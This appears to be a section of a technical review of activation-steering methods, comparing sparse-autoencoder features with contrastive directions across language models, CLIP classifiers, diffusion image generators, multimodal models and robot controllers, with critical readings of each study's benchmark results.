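About three-quarters of the lead over SDCV comes from questions about scope. Averaged over the other six question types, the lead is less than two points. At layer 20, the averages were almost equal (86.5 for Morise's method and 85.8 for SDCV), and SDCV did better on scope.

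The differences were larger on Llama 3.1 8B. Morise's method scored 85 per cent on evidence and 89.5 on alternatives, compared with 49 and 57 for SDCV, but SDCV led on scope, 72.5 to 49.5. The selection rule can make a large difference, but neither rule was better for every target.

In a separate test on 100 jailbreak prompts, Morise compared a simpler version of the method with SDCV and the direct sparse translation of Contrastive Activation Addition. The simpler version scored highest on overall safety among the steering methods. Only four of its ten most influential features were obviously related to safety or refusal. The others responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Morise did not test ordinary difference-in-means, so these experiments compare selection rules but don't show whether an SAE was needed.

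### Letting the features depend on the prompt

All these methods choose their features before the user's prompt arrives. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes steering less effective when the goal is to improve replies in general. The study used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts to build a dense steering direction, a fixed set of SAE features, and a method that chooses features for each prompt.

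The prompt-dependent method uses one SAE in an early or middle layer to describe the prompt and another in a late layer to steer the reply. Before deployment, it records which late features are more common in rejected responses when a given prompt feature is prominent. For a new prompt, it finds the prompt's most frequent features and reduces the late features associated with rejected responses. It edits a feature only on tokens where that feature is already active.

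MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a language model grades out of 10, gave these results:

| | Unsteered | Dense direction | Fixed features | Features chosen for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.32 | 3.49 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.36 | 4.33 | 5.02 |

On the smaller model, the dense direction improved the replies while the fixed sparse features made them worse, although both came from the same pairs. Choosing features for each prompt also improved the replies, but scored only 0.07 above the dense direction. On the larger model, choosing features for each prompt was the only one of the three steering methods that helped.

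On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of open-ended replies, however, the prompt-dependent method scored 20.0 on the larger Gemma, below the unsteered model's 21.1. The prompt-dependent and fixed-feature methods also differ in when they edit a token, so Wedgwood and colleagues' results do not isolate the effect of choosing features for each prompt.

### Splitting a contrastive vector into parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small SAE on activation differences. It splits a contrastive vector into parts that a user can steer separately. Two control experiments show how much of the parts' greater consistency came from the SAE and how much from the filter that selected them.

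In one control, they replaced the SAE's directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter. In the other, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the size of the differences. Consistency is the average similarity between the concepts that a direction introduced into different replies. The averages below cover the seven combinations of model, layer and dataset in which every method produced at least one usable direction, except in the last column, which covers all eight combinations.

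| | Average consistency | Usable directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | – |
| Random differences, filtered | 0.30 | 13 |
| SAE directions, filtered | 0.42 | 36 |
| SVD directions, filtered | 0.42 | 29 |

Filtering random differences achieved about a third of the SAE's improvement over the whole vector. SVD matched the SAE on average and scored higher in five of the eight combinations, so consistent directions did not require sparse features.

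The SAE had a different advantage: it gained more usable directions than SVD when Hiramatsu and colleagues enlarged both. On one model and a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, increasing the SAE's dictionary from 16 to 128 features raised the number of usable directions from 7 to 33, and the concepts became more specific. The same increase for SVD raised the number only from 7 to 11, and the concepts did not become more specific. An SAE is therefore more useful for many narrow controls than for a few consistent ones.

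Splitting a vector can also reveal unwanted parts. The vector from safe to unsafe replies contained directions for cyberattacks and misinformation, but also one for warning that an activity is illegal. Steering with the whole vector would have pushed the model towards all of them. However, the experiments on consistency do not measure whether a part steers towards a chosen goal better than the whole vector does.

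### What each ingredient adds

Contrast appears to account for most of the steering effect. In He and colleagues' tests, Contrastive Activation Addition without an SAE produced most of the improvement, and the sparse methods still used comparisons to choose their features. The sparse space has little effect by itself, as the algebra predicts, and it did harm when features were selected crudely. It helps by letting researchers keep some parts of a contrast and drop others.

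SDCV, He and colleagues' method and the jailbreak defence each added the sparse space and a selection rule together, so it remains unclear how much of their reported gains equally careful selection could provide without an SAE. SVD already matched the SAE on consistency, and Xenos and colleagues' subspace method repaired most of the damage from a planted confound using only ordinary activations. A researcher with good contrast pairs should therefore try these simpler methods first, and use an SAE if these methods cannot separate the vector's side effects from its intended effect.

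## Experiments on image classification

Image classification is easier to score than text generation because every image has a correct label and no language model has to judge the result. The main experiments without negative examples use VS2, which amplifies all SAE features active for an image.

### Accuracy with VS2

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested VS2 on CIFAR-100, on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of objects and animals. They used two versions of CLIP. ViT-B/32 cuts an image into patches 32 pixels wide, while ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide and so works with finer detail. For each dataset, they trained SAEs on its training images without the labels. VS2 therefore needs images similar to the ones it will classify, but no labels or contrast sets.

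The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| | CIFAR-100, B/32 | CIFAR-100, B/16 | Birds, B/32 | Birds, B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.07 | 63.96 | 51.76 | 55.06 | 56.64 | 61.08 |
| SAE reconstruction | 58.22 | 63.42 | 48.08 | 51.43 | 36.33 | 54.84 |
| Reconstruction with amplified features | 62.69 | 66.81 | 49.41 | 53.28 | 39.49 | 58.81 |
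| VS2 | 64.52 | 68.08 | 52.69 | 56.14 | 58.14 | 62.92 |

VS2 beat plain CLIP in all six cases, by 3.45 and 4.12 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.93 and 1.08 points on the bird dataset. The bird test set has 5,794 images, so a gain of 0.93 points means about 54 more images classified correctly. With ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, the gains were 1.64 points on CIFAR-100, 1.76 on the bird dataset and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet.

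Accuracy in some classes changed much more than these averages. With ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 55 to 80 per cent for tractors and from 35 to 58 per cent for forests. Plain CLIP had tended to mistake tractors for lawn mowers and forests for pine trees. Other classes lost accuracy, but the largest losses were smaller than the largest gains.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction lowered CLIP's accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 26 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried this at the final layer, as in the table, and at every layer. VS2 avoids most of this loss because it keeps the original activation and adds only the difference between the amplified and plain reconstructions. The amplification itself seems to help. Even when the reconstruction replaced the activation, amplification raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.5 points over the plain version.

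Steering more layers did not improve accuracy further. With ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 68.08 per cent with steering at only the last layer, 65.72 per cent at the last two, and 59.36 per cent at the last three, which is lower than the accuracy of plain CLIP.

### Whether VS2 needs the SAE

Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report running the SAE-free control, x + a(x − b), which moves each image away from the average, so we cannot credit the gains to sparse features.

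An older method comes close to the missing control. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, subtract half of the average image embedding μ from each image's embedding x. This can be rewritten as

x − μ/2 = ½[x + (x − μ)]

CLIP compares directions, so the factor of ½ makes no difference, which leaves the control with a = 1. VS2's best setting on CIFAR-100 was a = 1.05. The match is not exact, because Zhou and colleagues work on the final embedding and also subtract half of the average text embedding from each label's embedding.

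This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 from 63.9 to 65.5 per cent, using an average over just 100 unlabelled images. The gain is about half of VS2's, from a higher baseline. Zhou and colleagues tested a milder variant on the larger models, on top of averaging each prediction over flipped and cropped copies of the image. The variant added 3.4 points for ViT-B/16 and 2.8 for ViT-L/14, compared with VS2's 4.12 and 1.64. The two studies' baselines differ too much to say which method is better, but a large part of VS2's gain may come from moving away from the mean.

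The choice of SAE also made little difference to accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried 13 combinations of dictionary size and k on CIFAR-100, and accuracy stayed between 64.10 and 64.61 per cent. Yet the steering vectors from these SAEs were often very different. The vectors from one pair were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14, but gave accuracies of 64.42 and 64.43 per cent. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that matter.

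The size of the gains also depends on how the researchers chose the amplification γ and the steering strength λ. They tried a grid of values on each dataset with ViT-B/32 and picked the best, but they don't mention using a separate set of images for this search. If they searched on the test images, the reported gains are somewhat too high, which matters most for the one-point gains. However, every combination on the grid beat plain CLIP, so tuning alone cannot explain the improvement. They describe the best settings as those where λγ lies between 2 and 3, but since only λ(γ − 1) affects the result, that rule would not hold for very different values of γ.

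### Features that reconstruct and features that classify

An SAE learns features that help it rebuild activations, and these don't necessarily separate one class from another. One feature in the bird SAE responded to birds with grey upper parts and white underparts, including Western, California, Herring and Slaty-backed gulls. It helps rebuild the activations of all these gulls, but while amplifying it makes a Western gull look more like a gull, it doesn't help distinguish it from a California gull. This may be why VS2 helps so little with bird species.

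SAEs with better reconstruction did not give larger gains either. With ViT-B/32, the SAE for birds had the lowest FVU of the three, at 0.25, but gave the smallest gain. The SAE for Tiny-ImageNet had an FVU of 0.51 and gave a larger gain.

To test whether the dictionaries contained useful directions, Chatzoudis and colleagues took the ten images in each class that CLIP classified most confidently and averaged their sparse features. They then steered each test image with the average for its true class. Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, 91.0 on the bird dataset and 90.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. This method can't be used to classify new images because it requires knowing the true class, but it shows that the SAEs can represent directions strong enough to correct most of CLIP's mistakes. Some of these directions are very similar. Those for beetles and cockroaches have a cosine similarity of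 0.91, so steering towards one class would often steer towards the other as well.

They also tried to train the SAE towards the task. Their variant, called PASS, adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss:

w ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ is the list of feature levels for a training image, z̄ is the average list for its class, and w is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes images of the same class to activate the same features. PASS needs a label for every training image, but not for the images it later classifies.

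With ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, PASS reached 70.64 per cent accuracy, 6.12 points above VS2. In the other five cases it made almost no difference, with changes between −0.20 and +0.49 points. On CIFAR-100, raising w from 0.1 to 2 made the SAE better for steering but worse at reconstruction, with accuracy rising from 68.80 to 70.76 per cent and FVU from 0.34 to 0.57.

### Adding a contrast with VS2++

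VS2++ brings in negative examples by comparing each test image with similar training images:

1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the test image, using a separate vision model called DINOv2.
2. Label these neighbours, either with CLIP's own guesses or with their true labels.
3. Put the neighbours with the most common label in the positive group and the rest in the negative group.
4. Subtract the negative group's average feature levels from the positive group's, decode the result, and add it to the test image's activation.

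The paper's formulas differ slightly at step 3, where the positive group is the neighbours whose guessed label matches CLIP's guess for the test image. In both versions the negatives are hard cases because they also resemble the test image.

For comparison, Chatzoudis and colleagues built a contrastive vector from the same two groups in ordinary CLIP space. They also tested retrieval alone, which mixes the test image's embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. They list retrieval alone with the results for true labels, but its formula uses no labels.

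| | CIFAR-100, B/32 | CIFAR-100, B/16 | Birds, B/32 | Birds, B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.07 | 63.96 | 51.76 | 55.06 | 56.64 | 61.08 |
| Retrieval alone | 76.43 | 69.78 | 58.32 | 60.65 | 72.53 | 67.84 |
| Ordinary contrast, guessed labels | 77.22 | 78.97 | 47.89 | 53.95 | 74.06 | 76.79 |
| VS2++, guessed labels | 77.11 | 79.14 | 52.81 | 57.02 | 72.12 | 76.92 |
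| VS2++, true labels | 81.95 | 85.40 | 58.84 | 61.91 | 73.27 | 81.55 |

VS2++ scored higher than the ordinary contrast in four of the six cases with guessed labels, and in four of six with true labels. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and true labels, however, it scored clearly lower, at 73.27 per cent against 80.38.

The two kinds of contrast should give similar results, because VS2++ keeps every feature in its comparison. With guessed labels, three of the six gaps were below 0.2 points. The sparse version had a clear advantage only on the birds, where it led by 4.9 and 3.1 points. CLIP mislabels almost half of the bird images, so the positive and negative groups are unreliable there, and the ordinary contrast did worse than no steering. Dropping the weak features may remove some of the noise from these wrong labels.

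Much of the improvement over plain CLIP comes from retrieval, which by itself added 5.6 to 15.9 points. DINOv2 adds its own information about which images look alike. On Tiny-ImageNet, retrieval worked best when it used only the test image's neighbours and ignored the test image's own CLIP embedding.

The benefit of contrast is much less consistent. Compared with retrieval alone, VS2++ with guessed labels was about 9 points better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, within a point on the same datasets with ViT-B/32, and 3.6 to 5.5 points worse on the birds. Even the 9-point gains may overstate the benefit. Retrieval alone did worse on those two datasets with ViT-B/16 than with ViT-B/32, although plain CLIP did better, so the retrieval settings may have suited only one of the models. The comparison also omits the simpler baseline of giving each test image the most common guessed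 label among its neighbours.

Using true labels improved VS2++ by another 1.2 to 6.3 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this setting unrealistic and treat it as an upper bound. Their headline gain of 21.44 points on CIFAR-100 used true labels, and the same model gained 15.18 points on that dataset with CLIP's own predictions.

### Turning steering off for badly reconstructed images

VS2 can fail under distribution shift, when the images to be classified differ from those the SAE was trained on. The SAE then reconstructs them badly, so Chatzoudis and colleagues use a gate that leaves an image unsteered if its FVU is above a threshold.

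On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, gating at one threshold gave lower accuracy than both plain CLIP and steering every image. The gated classifier uses the steered prediction for well-reconstructed images (those with low FVU) and plain CLIP's prediction for the rest, so steering must have lowered accuracy on the well-reconstructed images and raised it on the others. This is the reverse of what the gate relies on.

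On Tiny-ImageNet, one version of the gate left steering on for 99 per cent of the images. Turning it off for the rest can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the reported drop is larger. Either the runs with and without the gate differed in some other way, or one of the figures is wrong. A user who expects unfamiliar images should therefore test the gate on some labelled examples before relying on it.

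### How many CLIP features can steer

VS2 amplifies whichever features are active. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) instead studies what individual features do and switches off selected ones to remove unwanted attributes. Its SAEs were trained on each layer of ViT-B/32 and have 49,152 features each.

Their steerability measure uses a vocabulary of 5,000 words. For each image, CLIP gives every word a probability, p before steering and p′ after the researchers set a feature to a fixed level at every patch. The feature's steerability is

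S = average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

where the sum runs over the words. If steering moves almost all the probability to one word that was unlikely before, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability equally over n such words, S is about 1/n. The researchers counted a feature as steerable if S was above 0.1, which corresponds to fewer than ten words.

In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of features usually passed this test. Of the 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100 could move nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The rest had little effect or spread the probability over many words. The measure does not depend on whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would score about 0.5.

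Joseph and colleagues also steered with "neurons", the individual numbers in the activation. A similar share of neurons and features were steerable, but the SAE has 64 times as many features as there are neurons. Steering with a quarter of the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering with a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. Each neuron therefore reached more words on average, but the SAE gives users more words to choose from because its dictionary is so large.

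### Removing hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues next looked for features linked to misleading attributes. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender, and the misleading attribute was blond hair. In Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading attribute was the background (water or land).

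They selected the features by a direct comparison. They split the training images into those with the attribute and those without it, and kept every feature for which

mean level with attribute − mean level without attribute > τ

They then set these features to zero while CLIP ran. The SAE learned its dictionary without labels, but choosing which features to zero required a label for hair colour or background on every training image. The images without the attribute served as negative examples, so the procedure as a whole is contrastive. The researchers also tuned the threshold τ separately for each layer on labelled validation images.

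They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and attribute CLIP handled worst. "Strict" means the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy on the validation images. "Relaxed" means they accepted a loss of up to 4 per cent in the other groups. Each figure is for the best layer.

| Worst-group accuracy | Plain CLIP | SAE features, strict | SAE features, relaxed | Neurons, relaxed |
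|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% | 80.56% |
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.60% | 22.43% |

Switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selection mattered. The sparse space also mattered, because the same selection rule worked much less well with neurons. Neurons are a fairly weak baseline, though, since a concept rarely corresponds to a single neuron. A difference-in-means vector computed from the same two sets of images would have better tested whether the SAE was necessary.

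The gains under the strict rule are small. The worst-group figures for CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 images. If so, the rise from 77.78 to 81.11 per cent is six more correct answers. Taking the best of twelve layers and several SAEs also favours lucky results. On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified most of the worst group even under the relaxed rule. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a larger improvement in worst-group accuracy on that dataset, 22.6 per cent, after splitting CLIP's final image embedding into 50 concepts and removing those for the background.

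### Ignoring text written on images

CLIP can recognize text in images, so writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can cause it to classify the image as a tiger. To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues compared photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with copies that had a misleading label written on them. They selected the features that were more active on the copies, added others with similar decoder directions, and switched off all 495, about 1 per cent of the dictionary. This lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points.

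They compared this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that trains one token to put before each class name. The table shows accuracy on three sets of photographs containing misleading text.

| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features switched off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

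By itself, the SAE method beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, by one point, although the paper's summary describes it as state of the art. Combining the two methods gave a clear improvement on one set. They are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes only the text side of CLIP and the SAE method changes only the image side.

Later work suggests that an SAE is not essential for this task. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) switches off attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. It ranks the heads by how strongly they attend to the part of an image that contains text. It then works down the list, switching off a head if this improves accuracy on images with misleading text, and stops once accuracy on clean images has fallen by a percentage point. The method needs no SAE or gradient descent, and it raised accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100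 with written text by up to 22.06 per cent. It needs labelled images with and without text, much as Joseph and colleagues' selection did.

The newest method needs no class labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, train a separate sparse dictionary for each attention head and look for heads whose features respond to text. One sign is that a feature is active on images that share similar words but otherwise look nothing alike. Another is how much a feature depends on patches containing text compared with the rest of the image, which they measure by pasting text onto unlabelled images at known positions. They then redirect the selected heads' attention from the image patches to the CLS token. Across five versions of CLIP and four test sets, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9 per cent and lowered it by at most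 1 per cent on ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues also propose a gate to leave clean images unchanged. The gate suppresses a head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its average over a set of images without text. The method needs no class labels, but it relies on images chosen because they lack the unwanted attribute.

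## Experiments on image generation, multimodal models and robot control

Researchers steered image generators years before they steered language models, and from early on they did so both with and without labelled examples.

### Attribute directions in early image generators

The early experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) averaged the codes of a few smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces. The resulting code produced a picture of a smiling man.

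Collections such as CelebA label each photograph for dozens of attributes, so researchers could compute a direction for each attribute from images with and without it. These directions picked up confounds, just as contrastive vectors in language models do. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) found that women smile more often than men in CelebA, so the "smiling" direction also made men's faces look more feminine. White corrected this by balancing men and women across the smiling and non-smiling images.

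Other methods found directions first, and people named them afterwards. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied principal component analysis to a GAN's internal codes, and users then looked at how each component changed the picture. Some components changed the camera angle, the zoom or the lighting. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) found a direction that removed the background.

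Methods based on labels could edit only labelled attributes, a limit that methods without labels avoided, though these might miss the attribute a user wanted or mix it with others. Neither kind of method could add an object that the GAN had never learned to generate, and editing an existing photograph first required a latent code that reproduced it.

### Matching activations in diffusion models

Text-to-image diffusion models have largely replaced GANs. They start from random noise and remove it over one or more steps, guided by a written prompt. Steering usually edits the activations of the network that removes the noise.

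Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use a contrastive method that changes the spread of the activations as well as their average. For each number in the activation, they record its values on source prompts and on target prompts, sort both lists, and fit a straight line from one to the other:

T(a) = ωa + β

Suppose the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8. Difference-in-means adds 4 to each source value, which gives 5, 6 and 7. The average is right but the values are too close together. The fitted line has ω = 2 and β = 2 and gives exactly 4, 6 and 8. (The paper's printed formula for ω divides by the spread of the target values, which would give ½ here. Minimising the squared error requires the spread of the source values.)

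The steering strength λ sets how far the activation moves towards its new value:

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Setting λ = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and λ = 1 applies the full shift. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, so each fit accounts for the edits to earlier layers.

One set of experiments steered two image generators, SDXL and FLUX. The steering edited every normalisation layer of the noise-removing network in SDXL, and the output of most residual layers in FLUX. The data for each style were 2,048 image captions and the same captions with style tags added, such as "cyberpunk" or "watercolour". The untagged captions served as matched negative examples, and nobody had to label any images.

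Steering SDXL at full strength raised the share of images that CLIP recognised as having the target style from about 12 to 95 per cent. The images kept about 80 per cent of their similarity to the original caption. CLIP classified each image only as "a picture of" the style or "a picture of something", so an image in a related style might also have counted. Asking for a style in the prompt is easier, but gives little control over its strength.

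Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to stop the models from drawing things that a prompt rules out. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one. Moving activations from captions that mention the elephant towards captions that don't made the elephant gradually disappear. A vector from a linear classifier also controlled style, but tended to exaggerate it and distort the content. It couldn't remove objects, because the strength needed destroyed the rest of the picture.

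The rescaling by ω may matter less than these results suggest. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, shifting the averages alone cut the share of toxic replies from 4.17 to 0.54 per cent, compared with 0.56 per cent for the full method. For introducing a concept into text, the full method worked best at a strength of about 1, while the plain shift needed about 2.5. The main benefit of rescaling therefore seems to be that users don't have to search for a good strength.

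### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that can produce an image in one step. They chose the four transformer blocks with the most effect on the image from the eleven that take the prompt as input. They generated images from 1.5 million prompts and trained the SAEs on the updates that these blocks add to the residual stream. Each update covers a 16 × 16 grid of positions, giving 384 million training vectors per block. The main SAEs have 5,120 features each.

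A user steers the model by adding a feature's decoder direction at chosen positions in the grid. For example, adding a "tiger texture" feature put tiger stripes on a pirate's face but not on the rest of the picture. Features learned from one-step generation also worked in four-step generation with SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL model.

The four blocks appear to have different roles. Features in one mostly affect the composition of the image, those in a second add local detail, and those in a third change colour and texture. The fourth block's role is unclear, and editing its features had only subtle effects.

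For a quantitative test, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. They then moved features from the pig into the bunny image. They chose the features with this score:

score = share of total feature activity inside the pig − share inside the bunny

The selection is contrastive because a feature's score is its share of the activity inside the pig minus its share inside the bunny. A feature that accounts for 30 per cent of the activity inside the pig and 2 per cent inside the bunny scores 0.28.

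The ordinary-activation baseline added the pig's activations and subtracted the bunny's in the same regions. For a given amount of change to the original picture, SAE features brought the result closer to the edited prompt than the baseline did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved somewhere else. Each kind of edit had only 20 to 47 examples.

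Surkov and colleagues call the ordinary baseline "highly effective". The more features they moved, the closer the SAE results came to the baseline's, as the algebra for sparse contrasts predicts. The SAE's advantage therefore comes from moving only some of the features, not from editing one part of the picture, which the baseline could also do.

### Directions from text that improve vision

Most models that read images and write text consist of an image encoder attached to an existing language model. The encoder turns the image into extra tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions computed in the original, text-only language model could steer the combined model.

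They first showed a yellow-orange image to PaliGemma2 10B, which is built on Gemma 2 9B, and added Gemma's SAE feature for "red" to the image tokens. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then, above a strength of 75, to red.

The main experiments tried to make models better at counting and at judging where objects are. For each skill, the researchers collected sentences in which one word, called the anchor, expresses the concept. They then computed three directions:

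- **Mean shift** is the average activation at the anchor words minus the average at other words in the same sentences.
- **The probe** is the direction that a linear classifier uses to separate the same two groups of words.
- **The SAE direction** averages the decoder directions of features that are strongly active on the anchor words. A language model, o3-mini, first reads each feature's description and discards the irrelevant ones.

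Mean shift and the probe are contrastive methods that use the other words as negative examples. The SAE method needs none, because o3-mini filters out features that are active on everything. Few studies compare contrastive and non-contrastive steering this directly, using the same sentences for both.

The researchers chose the layer and strength on CV-Bench and kept them fixed on five other datasets. They used 25 to 50 questions from each new dataset to decide whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three models.

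| Dataset and skill | Prompt | Probe | Mean shift | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A, position | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| What'sUp-B, position | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| BLINK, position | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| CLEVR, counting | 2.7 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| Super-CLEVR, counting | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Mean shift had the highest average gain and beat the SAE direction in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The CLEVR results inflate the averages for both methods. Mean shift raised one model's accuracy on CLEVR from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent, but raised the same model's accuracy on Super-CLEVR by only two points. Without CLEVR, the average gains are about 4.5 points for mean shift and 3.3 for the SAE.

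The paper's summary attributes a 3.3-point gain in counting on CV-Bench to mean shift, but the detailed results show that the SAE achieved it. Mean shift gained at most 2.7 points, and the gap between the two methods is one answer out of 150 test questions.

Prompting helped much less here than in AxBench, where it was the strongest method. Gan and colleagues suggest that instructions cannot improve a model's visual perception. The vector built for object attributes also improved answers about position, so part of the gain may come from a more general effect on how the model uses the image.

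### Training CLIP to be sparse

Such a model can also be steered through its image encoder. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP to produce sparse output, so that it needs no SAE. They widened the output from 768 to 55,296 numbers and passed it through ReLU. In the version they used for steering, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the numbers were active for a typical input. This version averaged 75.1 per cent accuracy on six general image classification benchmarks, the same as an ordinary CLIP model they trained for comparison.

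Most of the resulting features respond to both images and text, whereas earlier SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space produced features that mostly responded to only one. This makes features easy to select. A user can pass the word "cat" through the text encoder and steer with the features it activates most, without any positive or negative images.

In the steering test, the researchers connected this encoder to Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model for the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they set the top features of the correct label to zero and raised the top features of a randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Setting one or two features to a strength of 2 worked well. At high strengths, changing more features made abnormally long answers more common, which the researchers took as a sign that steering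 had damaged the model.

This is good evidence that steering can work without negative examples, but Qin and colleagues did not compare their method with a contrastive vector. The method also doesn't help with steering an existing CLIP model, because the sparsity has to be part of the training.

### Successful and failed robot episodes

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Contrastive steering suits these models because a robot that attempts a task several times often produces both successes and failures. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used about 15 attempts per task to steer the part of the model that produces movements.

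Their method uses conceptors, the matrices that Postmus and Abreu applied to language models. If a set of activations has variance s along a direction, its conceptor multiplies that direction by

s / (s + 1/α²)

where α is a setting called the aperture. With α = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent.

COAST fits one conceptor to the successes and another to the failures, then combines them. If the two conceptors keep fractions p and q of the same direction, the combined fraction is

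c = 1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

A direction with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 matters mainly in successes, and its c is 0.73. A direction with p = q = 0.9 matters equally in successes and failures, and its c is only 0.10. The method multiplies the robot's activation along each direction by 1 − β + βc, where β is the steering strength. With β = 0.3, the first direction keeps 92 per cent of its size and the second keeps 73 per cent. The method never amplifies a direction, and it shrinks those that matter in both successes and failures more than those that matter mainly in successes.

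COAST also uses different information from difference-in-means. It centres each group on its own average before fitting, which removes the difference between the averages and leaves only how the activations vary within each group.

Miao and colleagues compared COAST with two contrastive baselines that add a vector at the same layer. The first vector is the mean activation in successes minus the mean in failures. The second is a sparse version of this difference, made with an SAE trained for each task. To compute it, they subtracted the average feature levels in failures from those in successes, dropped features that were rarely active or similarly active in both groups, and decoded the rest.

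The table gives the average success rate in per cent on simulated tasks. π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T are vision-language-action models, while Diffusion Policy is a robot controller without a large language model. The last column gives the results with one combined conceptor per task.

| Controller and benchmark | Unsteered | Mean difference | SAE difference | Conceptor, successes only | Conceptor, successes and failures |
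|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71 | 71 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43 | 47 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 59 | 62 | 69 | 73 | 75 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 36 | 42 | 39 | 45 |

The contrastive conceptor beat both baselines in every row. The MetaWorld rows cover ten of the 26 tasks on which the researchers steered π0.5. Across all 26, the success rate rose from 57 to 81 per cent.

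Fitting to failed attempts as well as successful ones added 13 points for π0.5 on both MetaWorld and LIBERO. In three other rows of the results table it changed the score by only −1 to 2 points, so successful attempts alone are apparently enough for some robots. Miao and colleagues say that the contrastive versions consistently beat the version fitted to successes alone, but their own results contradict this.

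The SAE difference beat the mean difference in five of the six rows. Both baselines used the same episodes and the same layer, so this is some of the better evidence that sparse features can improve a contrast. But the researchers tried strengths up to 2 for the SAE and only up to 1 for the mean difference, which may explain part of the lead.

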